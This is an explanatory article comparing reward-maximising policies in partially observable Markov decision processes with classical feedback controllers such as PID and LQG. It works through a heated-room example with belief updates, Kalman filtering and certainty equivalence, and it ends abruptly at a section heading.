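# Reward maximisation under partial observability and classical feedback control

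## What is a feedback controller, and what is a reward-maximising policy?

A feedback controller is a rule that chooses actions based on measurements of the process it acts on, and so corrects errors as they appear. Thermostats and car cruise control are everyday examples. A reward-maximising policy is a rule that chooses actions based on past observations and actions to collect as much numerical reward as possible, on average, over time. Such policies are the main subject of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. Both kinds of rule turn past measurements into actions, and they are identical in one well-understood case but differ in many others.

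### The feedback loop

A room with an electric heater and a thermometer illustrates feedback control. Control engineers call the process being controlled the plant, which here is the room and its heater. The occupant chooses a target temperature, such as 20 °C, called the setpoint. The controller subtracts the thermometer's reading from the setpoint to get the error, then uses the error to set the action, which is the heater's power. The air warms or cools, the thermometer gives a new reading, and the cycle repeats. A disturbance is any outside influence on the temperature, such as a cold night or an open window.

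A heater on a timer has no such loop, an arrangement engineers call open-loop control. It works well enough if every night is alike, but a timer cannot respond to an open window. Closing the loop fixes this but makes the controller depend on its sensor. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) separates disturbances, which act on the plant, from measurement noise, which corrupts only the reading. The two can look identical to the controller, even though it should add heat when the reading drops by a degree because someone opened a window and not when the thermometer merely jittered.

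One of the most widely used rules for turning errors into actions is the PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). Write e(t) for the error at time t and u(t) for the action. Then

u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + K_D · de(t)/dt

where K_P, K_I and K_D are constants, called gains, that an engineer tunes.

The proportional term responds to the present error. With K_P at 300 watts per degree and a room 2 degrees too cold, it supplies 600 watts. If the room needs a steady 600 watts to hold its temperature, proportional action alone leaves it 2 degrees below the setpoint. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps raising the power while the room is too cold. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so when the room is warming quickly towards 20 degrees, it cuts the heat before the room gets there. For a controller that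 sets a force from a position error, *Physical AI* compares the proportional term to a spring, the derivative term to a damper, and the integral term to a slowly adjusting bias that offsets a constant load. In practice engineers also filter the derivative term, because a noisy reading can change quickly even when the temperature is steady.

Pushing against the error does not guarantee that the error shrinks. A very simple model of the room shows why. Let x be the temperature's deviation from the setpoint, in degrees, at one time step, and x′ the deviation at the next. Suppose that

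x′ = x + u + w
y = x + v

where u is the heating or cooling that the controller adds (scaled to degrees per step), w is a random disturbance, y is the thermometer's reading of the deviation and v is the thermometer's noise. Left alone, this room has no tendency to return to the setpoint: a deviation persists until u or w changes it.

Without noise or disturbance, the proportional rule u = −kx turns a deviation x into x′ = (1 − k)x at the next step. With k = 0.5 the deviation halves at each step. With k = 1.5 it also halves in size, but changes sign each time. With k = 2.5 it grows, so a deviation of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, even though every action pushes in the right direction. Without delay, the deviation dies away for gains between 0 and 2. If the controller acts on the previous step's reading, the range shrinks to between 0 and 1.

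Closed-loop stability means that the plant and its controller together return towards the setpoint after a disturbance and do not drift away. It depends on both the plant and the controller, so the same rule with k = 1.5 is stable in the room with prompt readings but unstable in the room with late ones.

Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to compute the best sequence of actions over the next several steps. It applies only the first action, then repeats the calculation when the next measurement arrives.

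### The partially observable Markov decision process

The PID formula contains no model of the room and no measure of how bad it is to be off by a degree. The standard model behind reward-maximising policies, the partially observable Markov decision process, contains both. In the simpler Markov decision process, the agent always observes the exact state of its environment. Ronald Howard, who developed much of its theory, described it as a frog jumping from lily pad to lily pad. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) adds fog over the pond, so the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on and must decide where to jump from whatever clues it has.

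A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the following parts. The definition follows Spaan's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), but with a slightly simpler reward function.

- A set of states S, which the agent does not observe directly, and a set of actions A.
- Transition probabilities T(s, a, s′): the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends on the present state and action only, and not on how the environment got there. This is the "Markov" in the name.
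- A set of observations Ω, with observation probabilities O(s′, a, o): the chance of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′.
- A reward R(s, a), a number for each state and action.
- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward.

The agent's task is to maximise the expected discounted return,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

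where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward today, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. It also has a more concrete reading, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out: the sum equals the total undiscounted reward that the agent would expect if, after each step, the whole run ended with probability 1 − γ.

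A policy is a function from the entire history of observations and actions to the next action, or to a probability distribution over actions (Murphy, 2000, *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*). A PID controller fits this definition even if nobody has specified a reward for it, because its action depends only on the setpoint and on readings up to the present.

The trouble with histories is that they grow without limit. One might try to boil the history down to the single most probable state, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that this is not enough in general, because a sensible action can depend on how uncertain the agent is. Their choice is the belief state: the probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed and done so far. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief assigns to state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

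b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each possible new state. The factor in front of it weights each state by how probable the observation is in that state. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Spaan illustrates observation probabilities with two hidden states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Adapted to a heated room, the states are "window open" and "window shut", and the sensor is a crude draught detector. This version also assumes that the window changes state with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the heater does. The initial belief that the window is open is 0.5.

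The prediction leaves the belief at 0.5, since the window is as likely to have opened as to have shut. The detector then reads "open". The weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for open and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for shut, and dividing by their sum, 0.50, gives a belief of 0.80 that the window is open. At the next step, the prediction lowers the belief to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74, because the window may have moved. If the detector reads "open" again, the weights are 0.592 and 0.052, and the belief rises to about 0.92. If it reads "shut" instead, the weights are 0.148 and 0.208, and the belief falls to about 0.42. It falls below 0.5 because the newer reading counts for more than the older one, since the window has had time to change between them.

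Given the current belief, no further detail about past actions or observations would add any information about the current state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It follows that the agent can treat the belief itself as the state of a new problem, in which nothing is hidden, because the agent can always compute its own belief. Write V(b) for the largest discounted return that the agent can expect from belief b. It satisfies

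V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief that follows from b after action a and observation o. The best action at each belief is the one that attains the maximum. Solving this equation can be very hard, since there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two states, but it does reduce "find the best function of the whole history" to something definite.

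All of this assumes that the agent knows the transition and observation probabilities. Monahan states that in a POMDP the decision maker knows every element of the model and is uncertain only about the current state. An agent that must also learn the probabilities faces a larger problem.

### Two vocabularies

Murphy observes that control theory and AI address the same problem in slightly different language. The main terms line up as follows.

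| Reinforcement learning | Control theory | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Controller | The thermostat |
| Environment | Plant | The room and its heater |
| Action | Control input | Heater power |
| Observation | Measurement | Thermometer reading |
| Policy | Control law | The formula from readings to power |
| Reward | Negative cost | Minus the squared deviation, for example |
| Belief update | Filter | A running estimate of the true temperature |

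Some papers mix terms from the two fields. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), for example, defines the POMDP with rewards and a discount factor, but has a "controller" that computes the belief state and follows a "control strategy".

Some elements of a control problem have no separate counterpart in a POMDP. There is no setpoint, so the designer has to express the target through the reward, for example by penalising distance from 20 degrees. Disturbances are included in the transition probabilities, and measurement noise in the observation probabilities. The two fields also developed around different problems. Murphy (2000) described control theory as mainly concerned with continuous quantities, such as the path of a missile, and AI as mainly concerned with discrete ones, such as the play of a hand of bridge.

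A larger difference is in what the designer specifies. An engineer usually specifies a PID controller's law directly, as a formula with three gains, and then checks whether it controls the room well. For a reward maximiser, the designer specifies the reward, and a calculation or learning algorithm derives the law from it. The designer may never have looked at that law, and it can change if the reward, the discount factor or the model of the plant changes.

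Feedback controllers and reward-maximising policies differ in method, but this difference does not exactly match the boundary between the fields. Model predictive control and the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) both belong to control engineering, yet both derive their actions from a cost. LQR is a classical controller for linear plants with quadratic costs and a fully observed state. *Physical AI* notes that its optimum is conditional on the specified model, cost, horizon and information. The same caution applies to any law derived from a score.

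### A common origin

The two traditions share an ancestor in Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control engineer who set out the problem in an IBM Nordic Laboratory technical paper, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information* (1964), and then in a journal article, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). He later co-wrote a book on PID control. In the earlier work, he wrote down an expected total cost over a fixed number of steps and asked which function of the measurements minimised it, without assuming the form of the control law. He solved the problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. He also proved that the problem with incomplete information is equivalent to one with complete information whose states are probability distributions. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision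 Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) describes the 1965 article in detail.

Åström's last two theorems bound the optimal cost with imperfect measurements. It is at least the optimal cost with perfect knowledge of the state, and at most the cost of the best open-loop plan, which uses no measurements. For the heated room, the difference between the open-loop cost and the actual optimum is how much the thermometer's readings can lower the cost.

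This was probably not the first appearance of what researchers now call belief space, though Bowyer believes it was. Several people developed the idea, many of them working on control. Monahan credits Shiryaev and Dynkin with the first studies of control under incomplete state information, Drake with the first explicit POMDP model, and Striebel with proving that the belief suffices for a wide class of problems. Monahan also says that Åström and Aoki formulated their versions at about the same time as Striebel. Spaan adds a 1960 paper by Stratonovich.

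Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, took up the model next. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa, 2026) traces the main steps. In 1973, Smallwood and Sondik showed that over a finite number of steps the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief, so a finite list of vectors can represent it exactly. Sondik extended the analysis to an infinite future with discounting in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). In 1982, Monahan surveyed applications in machine maintenance, quality control and internal auditing. Kaelbling and colleagues brought the methods into AI in the 1990s, using a robot lost in an office building as their opening example and stating that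 the techniques came from operations research.

### The room as a POMDP

The earlier room model, x′ = x + u + w with the reading y = x + v, becomes a POMDP when given a reward. The hidden state is the deviation x, the action is u and the observation is y. Let w and v be independent Gaussian noise, with values that follow bell curves centred on zero. The transition probabilities then form a bell curve around x + u, and the observation probabilities form one around x. Because x is continuous, the belief is a probability density, and integrals replace the sums in the update formula. A natural reward is −(x² + ρu²), where the positive number ρ sets the weight of heater effort relative to discomfort.

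A control engineer could use u = −ky for this room and adjust k until the temperature stayed acceptably close to its target. Someone seeking a reward-maximising policy would take ρ, the discount factor and the sizes of the two noises as given, and look for the function of all the readings and actions so far that gives the highest expected discounted return. That function need not be linear or resemble a controller an engineer would design.

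## When is the best policy an ordinary linear controller?

For the heated room, the best function is linear. When a plant has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, and the designer knows all its constants, the reward-maximising policy uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the readings, then multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain to give the action. Control engineers call the problem of finding this policy the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. Its solution relies on a result that holds for every POMDP and on some properties that few other POMDPs have.

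### Planning over beliefs

Åström's general result reduces a POMDP to a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs. Researchers call this problem the belief MDP, as in *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026).

Polytechnique Montréal's *Problems with Partial Information*, a chapter of course notes, proves that a controller can do as well with the belief as with the full history. The proof works backwards from the last step. The expected cost at that step is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, so two histories that lead to the same belief have the same expected cost. The proof then assumes that the same is true of all costs from step k + 1 onwards. At step k, the belief fixes the expected immediate cost of each action and the probability of each next observation. The next belief depends only on the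 present belief, the action and that observation. Two histories with the same belief at step k therefore give every action the same total expected cost, and so have the same best action.

The history has to contain everything the agent observes, including any rewards it sees. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) includes past costs in the history because they can carry information about the hidden state. In the heated room, an agent that saw the reward −(x² + ρu²) and knew its own action could work out the exact size of the deviation and would be unsure only of its sign. The LQG problem assumes that the controller sees only the thermometer, not the reward.

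The reduction divides an optimal policy into an estimator, which computes the belief, and a control rule, which maps the belief to an action. In general the control rule needs the whole belief, not just a best guess. In the room with a window that may be open, suppose that heating incurs a penalty of 10 if the window is open and none if it is shut, while leaving the heater off incurs a penalty of 15 if the window is shut and none if it is open. If the belief that the window is open is 0.55, the expected penalty is 5.5 for heating and 6.75 for leaving the heater off. Heating is therefore better, but a rule that used only the best guess, that the window is open, would leave the heater off.

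Even when a policy is divided into an estimator and a control rule, the two cannot always be designed independently. As Polytechnique Montréal points out, an action in a general POMDP affects both the state and the quality of later observations, so a good control rule may accept a higher cost now for a better estimate later.

The belief can also be very large. If the state can take any real value, the belief is a whole probability curve, which may take more numbers to describe than the history it replaces. A smaller summary is just as good if it gives the same probabilities for the current state and can be updated from one step to the next, according to the definition in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). The LQG problem has such a summary because its belief is always a Gaussian, which is completely described by its mean and covariance.

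### The LQG problem and its solution

The plant in an LQG problem follows the equations

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)
y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the hidden state, u(t) the action and y(t) the reading. All three can be lists of numbers, in which case A, B and C are matrices. A describes how the state develops when left alone, B how the action moves it and C which combinations of the state the sensors measure. The disturbance w(t) and the sensor noise v(t) are Gaussian with mean zero. They are independent of each other and from one step to the next, with covariances W and V. (For a single number, the covariance is just the variance.)

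The policy should minimise the long-run average of

x(t)ᵀ Q x(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t)

where Q sets the cost of deviations and R the cost of effort. The symbol R is a weight here and not the reward function. For the heated room, A, B, C and Q all equal 1, and R is the effort weight ρ.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) writes this as a POMDP in the same way as the heated room. The two bell curves are centred on Ax + Bu and Cx, and the reward is minus the quadratic cost. The paper uses the average reward per step to keep the total finite over an endless run, where a reinforcement learning researcher might use a discount factor. In the heated room, discounting would keep the form of the policy but lower the control gain.

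Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of lecture slides, derives the optimal policy. Apart from a change of sign in the gain, it consists of three calculations at each step:

x̂⁻(t) = A x̂(t−1) + B u(t−1)
x̂(t) = x̂⁻(t) + L [ y(t) − C x̂⁻(t) ]
u(t) = −K x̂(t)

The first two lines are the Kalman filter. It predicts the state as x̂⁻(t) from the last estimate and the last action, then corrects the prediction by L times the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The result, x̂(t), is the mean of the belief. The third line multiplies this mean by the control gain K.

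Each gain comes from a Riccati equation, a quadratic equation in a matrix. For the control gain,

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA
K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

The matrix P is the price of a deviation: starting from state x, and not from the setpoint, adds xᵀPx to the total of all future costs. On the right-hand side, Q is the part of this price that falls due immediately. AᵀPA is what the deviation would go on to cost if the controller did nothing at this step, and the subtracted term is the saving from the best action. For the filter gain,

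Σ⁻ = AΣ⁻Aᵀ + W − AΣ⁻Cᵀ (CΣ⁻Cᵀ + V)⁻¹ CΣ⁻Aᵀ
L = Σ⁻Cᵀ (CΣ⁻Cᵀ + V)⁻¹

where Σ⁻ is the covariance of the error in the prediction, before the new reading arrives. The plant's dynamics carry the old uncertainty forward, the disturbance adds W to it, and the subtracted term is the uncertainty that a reading removes. The covariance after the reading is Σ = Σ⁻ − LCΣ⁻.

The two equations have the same form, with A and Aᵀ exchanged, Cᵀ in place of B, W in place of Q and V in place of R. They share only the matrix A, so the control gain K does not depend on the sensor C or the noise covariances W and V, and the filter gain L does not depend on B, which describes how actions move the state, or on the costs Q and R. A designer can therefore change the price of heating without changing the filter, or replace the thermometer without changing K. Constant gains exist under mild technical conditions, chiefly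 that the actions can influence every unstable part of the plant and that the readings reveal it.

### Why only the mean matters

The control gain ignores the uncertainty in the estimate for two separate reasons.

One is the quadratic cost. If the belief about the room's deviation has mean x̂ and variance Σ, the expected squared deviation is x̂² + Σ. Uncertainty adds to the cost, but it adds the same amount whatever the controller does now. The part of the expected future cost that depends on the present action is

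R u² + P (x̂ + u)²

which is smallest at u = −P/(R + P) · x̂. If the controller could see the true deviation x, the same calculation would give u = −P/(R + P) · x.

This is enough only if present actions cannot change later values of Σ, which holds here because the plant is linear. Suppose two copies of the room have exactly the same disturbances and thermometer noise, but the heater follows some policy in one and stays off in the other. At any moment the two temperatures differ by the sum of the past heater actions. The controller has a record of those actions, so it can subtract their effect from its readings and recover what the thermometer in the unheated room would have shown. The readings in the two rooms therefore contain the same information, and the error in the best estimate is the same in both. Polytechnique Montréal's *Linear Quadratic Problems* proves this for general matrices.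 No heater setting makes the thermometer more or less informative, so the controller gains nothing by experimenting.

The step is easy to get wrong in continuous time. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011), early authors commonly assumed without proof that the error covariance did not depend on the control law. A nonlinear law makes the readings non-Gaussian, and a proof has to rule out the possibility that it could extract more information from them than a linear law can. A popular textbook by Kwakernaak and Sivan proved the result for linear laws and then asserted that it held "without qualification". Georgiou and Lindquist prove it for every control law under which the feedback equations have exactly one solution for each possible noise path. The difficulty does not arise in discrete time, the setting here, because each action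 affects only later readings.

Certainty equivalence means acting on the best estimate as if it were the true state. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, trace the term to economics. Every POMDP allows a division into an estimator and a control rule, but certainty equivalence is a much stronger property, although writers use the word "separation" for both. In a general POMDP, the estimator passes the whole belief to the control rule, which may depend on every detail of it. Under certainty equivalence, the estimator passes on only the mean, and the control rule is the one that would be best if the state were visible and there were no disturbances.

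Derpich and Yüksel use the term "separation principle" for a property of intermediate strength, in which the best action depends on the readings only through the mean, but not necessarily in the way it would depend on a visible state. A variant of the heated room has this property without certainty equivalence. In this variant, heating and cooling carry no penalty, and the penalty for missing the setpoint is 3 per degree below it and 1 per degree above it. If the temperature were visible and nothing disturbed it, the best action would be u = −x, which brings the room exactly to the setpoint. With noise, the best policy aims a little high, so that the chance of ending up too cold is only one in four. If the disturbance has variance 1 and the thermometer noise has variance 2, the policy is u = −x̂ + 0.95. With thermometer noise of variance 6, it is u = −x̂ + 1.17. The controller still needs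 only the mean from the readings, because the variance of the belief follows a fixed course, but the control rule now depends on how noisy the thermometer is.

Certainty equivalence can be optimal even with some nonlinear sensors. For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that it is optimal if and only if past actions do not affect the covariance of the estimation error. Derpich and Yüksel confirm that certainty equivalence is optimal when actions have no such effect, but disprove the converse with a small counterexample. In it, the state starts out centred on zero, the first reading is always zero, and the second gives only the state's sign. The first action affects how informative the sign will be, since the sign gives little information about a state that has been pushed far to one side. But a first action of zero is best for both learning and control,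 so certainty equivalence is still optimal.

### The heated room worked by hand

Let the effort weight be R = 2, the disturbance variance W = 1 and the thermometer variance V = 2. The other constants, including Q, are all 1.

The control equation becomes P = 1 + P − P²/(2 + P), which simplifies to P² = P + 2. The positive solution is P = 2, so K = 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The controller cancels only half of the estimated deviation at each step because the objective penalises effort and later steps can remove the rest.

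The filter equation becomes Σ⁻ = Σ⁻ + 1 − (Σ⁻)²/(Σ⁻ + 2), or (Σ⁻)² = Σ⁻ + 2. The solution is Σ⁻ = 2, so L = 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The filter moves its prediction halfway towards each reading because the prediction and the thermometer have the same error variance. Each reading reduces the error variance from 2 to 1, and the next disturbance raises it back to 2.

Both gains equal one half only because the example uses the same pair of numbers, 1 and 2, for the costs and for the noise.

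Suppose the filter predicts a deviation of 0 and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too warm. The new estimate is 1 and the action is −0.5. The filter then predicts a deviation of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the next reading is 1.5, the estimate is halfway between 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1, and the action is again −0.5.

The filter and the gain collapse into a single formula. Since u(t−1) = −0.5 x̂(t−1), the last estimate was −2u(t−1), and the prediction is −2u(t−1) + u(t−1) = −u(t−1). The new estimate is the average of this prediction and the reading, and the action is minus half of that:

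u(t) = 0.25 u(t−1) − 0.25 y(t)

In the example above, the action is 0.25 × (−0.5) − 0.25 × 1.5 = −0.5, as before. If we write the earlier actions in terms of earlier readings, the action is minus one third of a weighted average of all the readings so far. The newest reading has a weight of 75%, the one before it about 19%, and each older reading has a quarter of the weight of the one after it. The policy is therefore a proportional controller with a smoothed sensor. An engineer could have built it without considering rewards or beliefs, yet no other policy, linear or nonlinear, achieves a lower average cost in this room.

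That cost follows from a formula in Stanford University's slides, which for the room reduces to QΣ + P(Σ⁻ − Σ) = 1 × 1 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 3 per step. Polytechnique Montréal splits the same total into PW = 2, the cost that would remain with a perfect thermometer, and 1 for having to estimate the temperature. Calculating the cost directly gives the same result, because under the optimal policy the average squared deviation is 7/3 and the average squared action is 1/3, and 7/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 3.

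Without the filter, if the controller applied the gain of 0.5 to the raw readings, with u(t) = −0.5 y(t), the average cost would rise to 4. The heater would respond to the thermometer's noise, and the average squared action would increase from 1/3 to 1.

A noisier thermometer changes the filter but not the control gain. With V = 6, the filter equation becomes (Σ⁻)² = Σ⁻ + 6, which gives Σ⁻ = 3, so L = 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3. The control equation does not contain V, so K is still 0.5.

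| Thermometer variance | Filter gain L | Control gain K | Optimal policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | u(t) = −0.5 y(t) | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | u(t) = 0.25 u(t−1) − 0.25 y(t) | 3 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | u(t) = 0.33 u(t−1) − 0.17 y(t) | 4 |

The complete policy depends on the sensor, even though K does not. If the thermometer shows a steady deviation of 1 degree, the action settles at −1/2 with the perfect thermometer, −1/3 with a variance of 2 and −1/4 with a variance of 6. Under certainty equivalence, the response to the *estimate* stays the same, but the controller responds less strongly to the readings as the sensor gets worse.

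These figures assume that each action can use the reading taken at the same step. Venkataraman and Seiler instead let the action depend only on earlier readings, to allow for delays in sensing and computing. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2026), lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark, gives both versions. The control gain is the same in both, but with the delay the controller applies it to the prediction x̂⁻(t) instead of the corrected estimate x̂(t). In the room with a thermometer variance of 2, the delay raises the average cost from 3 to 4, as much as raising the variance to 6 would without the delay.

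The constant gains apply to a long run in its steady state. At the start, if the initial deviation is very uncertain, the filter should give the thermometer more weight. With an initial variance of 10, the first three filter gains are 0.83, 0.57 and 0.52, and the third is already close to the limit. If the run has a fixed end, the control gain falls as the end approaches, because a later correction reduces the deviation over fewer remaining steps. If the final squared deviation is weighted the same as any other, the last three control gains are 0.49, 0.45 and 0.33. Neither sequence depends on the readings, so both can be computed before the run begins.

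Polytechnique Montréal's *Finite State Space Problems* identifies two main cases in which the belief can be computed exactly and efficiently: linear plants with Gaussian noise, and plants with a finite number of states. The linear Gaussian case with a quadratic cost is unusual among POMDPs because filtering is the hardest part, since the control rule is the same as for a visible state. For a finite plant such as the window, the filter takes a few lines of arithmetic, but there is no such shortcut to the control rule, which has to give an action for every possible belief.

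### What each assumption contributes

- Linear dynamics and linear readings. Without them the belief is generally not Gaussian, and there may be no finite list of numbers that describes it exactly. Actions may also change how accurate later estimates are, which breaks the argument about the two rooms.

- Quadratic cost. With other costs the best action can depend on how uncertain the estimate is, as it does in the room where cold costs more than heat.

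- Gaussian noise. Certainty equivalence survives without it, as long as the noise is independent of the actions, because neither half of the argument for it used the shape of the noise. The Kalman filter, though, no longer computes the exact mean of the belief in general. If the thermometer occasionally gives wild readings, for example, the best estimate largely ignores them, so the policy is no longer linear in the readings. The noise variance must also not depend on the state. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, considers a sensor whose noise variance is 1 + x². Starting from an estimate of zero, an action of 0 leads to a filter gain of 2/3 and an action of 2 to a gain of 2/7, so the choice of action affects how much the next reading reveals.

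- Known model. An unknown constant acts as another hidden state, and if it multiplies the action, the enlarged problem is not linear. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a reading that equals an unknown constant times the action, plus noise of variance 1. If the variance of the belief about the constant is 1, an action of 0 leaves it at 1 and an action of 2 reduces it to 0.2. Certainty equivalence ignores the value of that information and is generally not optimal. A model that is slightly wrong causes a different problem: John Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be optimal for its model and yet become unstable after a very small change in the plant.

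- One decision-maker who forgets nothing. A controller that cannot store its last estimate or its last action cannot run the filter. With two controllers that receive different information and cannot share it, a linear policy may not be the best even if everything else is linear, quadratic and Gaussian, as Hans Witsenhausen showed with a famous counterexample.

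## What does a good policy have to remember?

The optimal LQG policy for the heated room, u(t) = 0.25 u(t−1) − 0.25 y(t), stores one number, its last action. In that room, the memory lowers the cost only slightly. A proportional controller with no memory has a cost of 3.09 per step, compared with the optimal 3, once an engineer lowers its gain from 0.5 to 0.29 so that the heater responds less to noise.

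Now suppose someone leaves a door ajar and the room loses 1 degree at every step. The heater has to add 1 degree per step to hold the temperature steady. The LQG policy does this only once the thermometer reads 3 degrees too cold, so the room settles there. The retuned proportional controller does slightly worse, at 3.4 degrees. The LQG policy was optimal for a model in which disturbances at different steps are independent, so its memory has no variable for recording that this one persists.

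### Integral action as a belief

Write d(t) for the unmeasured, slowly drifting disturbance. To keep the algebra short, let the controller measure the deviation exactly:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

The policy keeps an estimate d̂ of the disturbance. At each step it compares the new temperature with the one it had predicted from the last temperature, the last action and the last estimate. The prediction error is

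ε(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) − u(t−1) − d̂(t−1)

The policy moves its estimate by a fraction l of this error. It then chooses an action that removes a fraction K of the deviation and cancels the estimated disturbance:

d̂(t) = d̂(t−1) + l ε(t)
u(t) = −K x(t) − d̂(t)

The previous action was u(t−1) = −K x(t−1) − d̂(t−1). Substituting this into the prediction error makes the two d̂ terms cancel, which leaves ε(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) + K x(t−1). Adding up all the corrections from step 1 to step t gives

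d̂(t) = d̂(0) + l [x(t) − x(0)] + lK [x(0) + x(1) + … + x(t−1)]

and the action is therefore

u(t) = −(K + l) x(t) − lK [x(0) + x(1) + … + x(t−1)] + constant

where the constant depends only on the starting values. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, with proportional gain K + l and integral gain lK. The integral term is the memory that a belief about a constant disturbance requires.

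With K = l = 0.5 and the door ajar (d = −1), a room that starts at the setpoint with d̂ = 0 has successive deviations of 0, −1, −1, −0.75, −0.5 and −0.31 degrees. The estimate moves from 0 to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, halving its error at each step, and the deviation decays to zero with a lag. In general, the error in the estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − l per step, and the deviation would shrink by a factor of 1 − K if the estimate were perfect. A designer can therefore set the two speeds separately by tuning K and l, which is harder to see when tuning K + l and lK.

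The PI controller is also exactly optimal for a suitable model. In this model, the disturbance follows a random walk whose steps have variance q, and the temperature has added independent noise of variance W, as before. The cost is quadratic in the deviation and in the heater's departure from the power that would hold the setpoint. (With a penalty on the raw power, a permanent offset can be worthwhile in some plants.) The best l is then the Kalman gain for estimating d, which satisfies l²/(1 − l) = q/W. This gives l = 1/2 when q is half of W, and l = 1/3 when q is a sixth of W. If W is zero, l is 1, and the policy attributes each prediction error entirely to the disturbance. If the disturbance never changes, the best gain falls towards zero over time, and the estimate becomes a plain average of everything seen so far.

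The belief form also explains a common fault in integral control, called windup. When the heater is at full power, the running sum of errors keeps growing even though a larger command adds no heat, and the room overshoots its target temperature once the door closes. The substitution above assumed that the heater delivered the power the controller commanded. An estimator that uses the power actually delivered avoids windup.

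### When a full PID controller is optimal

The derivative term appears when the plant has inertia. Take an object of unit mass at distance x from its setpoint, moving at velocity v. The controller pushes it with force u, and an unknown steady force d also acts on it, so dv/dt = u + d. The controller measures x and v, applies u = −K₁x − K₂v − d̂, and corrects d̂ at a rate of l times the gap between the actual and the predicted acceleration. The same substitution gives

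u = −(K₁ + lK₂) x − (K₂ + l) v − lK₁ ∫ x dt

Since v is the rate of change of x, this is a PID controller.

It is optimal if the plant is linear and second-order with known constants, the measurements are exact, the disturbance is a random walk plus white noise (independent from moment to moment), the cost is quadratic, and the run is long enough for the gains to settle. The cost must penalise force, because otherwise a larger force always reduces the error further and the gains have no finite optimum.

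Under these conditions, Bayesian calculation cannot improve on a controller with three fixed gains. A program that tracked the full belief could take over mid-run with only the integrator's value and the current measurements, because together they contain all the useful information about the past.

A good policy can remember less than the belief state. In the heated room, a setpoint that rises by 0.1 degrees per step has the same effect on the error as a steady heat loss of 0.1 degrees per step. The integrator's running sum records only their combined effect. The policy needs nothing else to choose the action, but the occupant could not use the sum to work out whether the door was open.

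Engineers often obtain integral action from optimal control without any belief about a disturbance. In *Linear-Quadratic Control System Design*, a Princeton lecture, Stengel (2015) adds the accumulated error to the plant's state as an extra variable and gives it a weight in the quadratic cost. The LQR calculation then returns a proportional-integral law, and Stengel shows that its error under a constant disturbance goes to zero. In the worked example, a lightly damped system with a natural frequency of one cycle per second must reach an output of 1 under a constant disturbance of −2. The weights are 1 on each state variable, 1 on effort and 10 on the accumulated error.

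In this version, the weight of 10 on accumulated error determines how fast the integrator acts. A small accumulated error has no value in itself, so the weight is a tuning parameter. In the belief version, the corresponding number depends on how quickly the disturbance drifts relative to the noise, which an engineer could in principle measure. Stengel also penalises how fast the control input changes, and the optimal law then includes a low-pass filter on the command, much like the filter engineers add to PID controllers by hand.

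### The internal model principle

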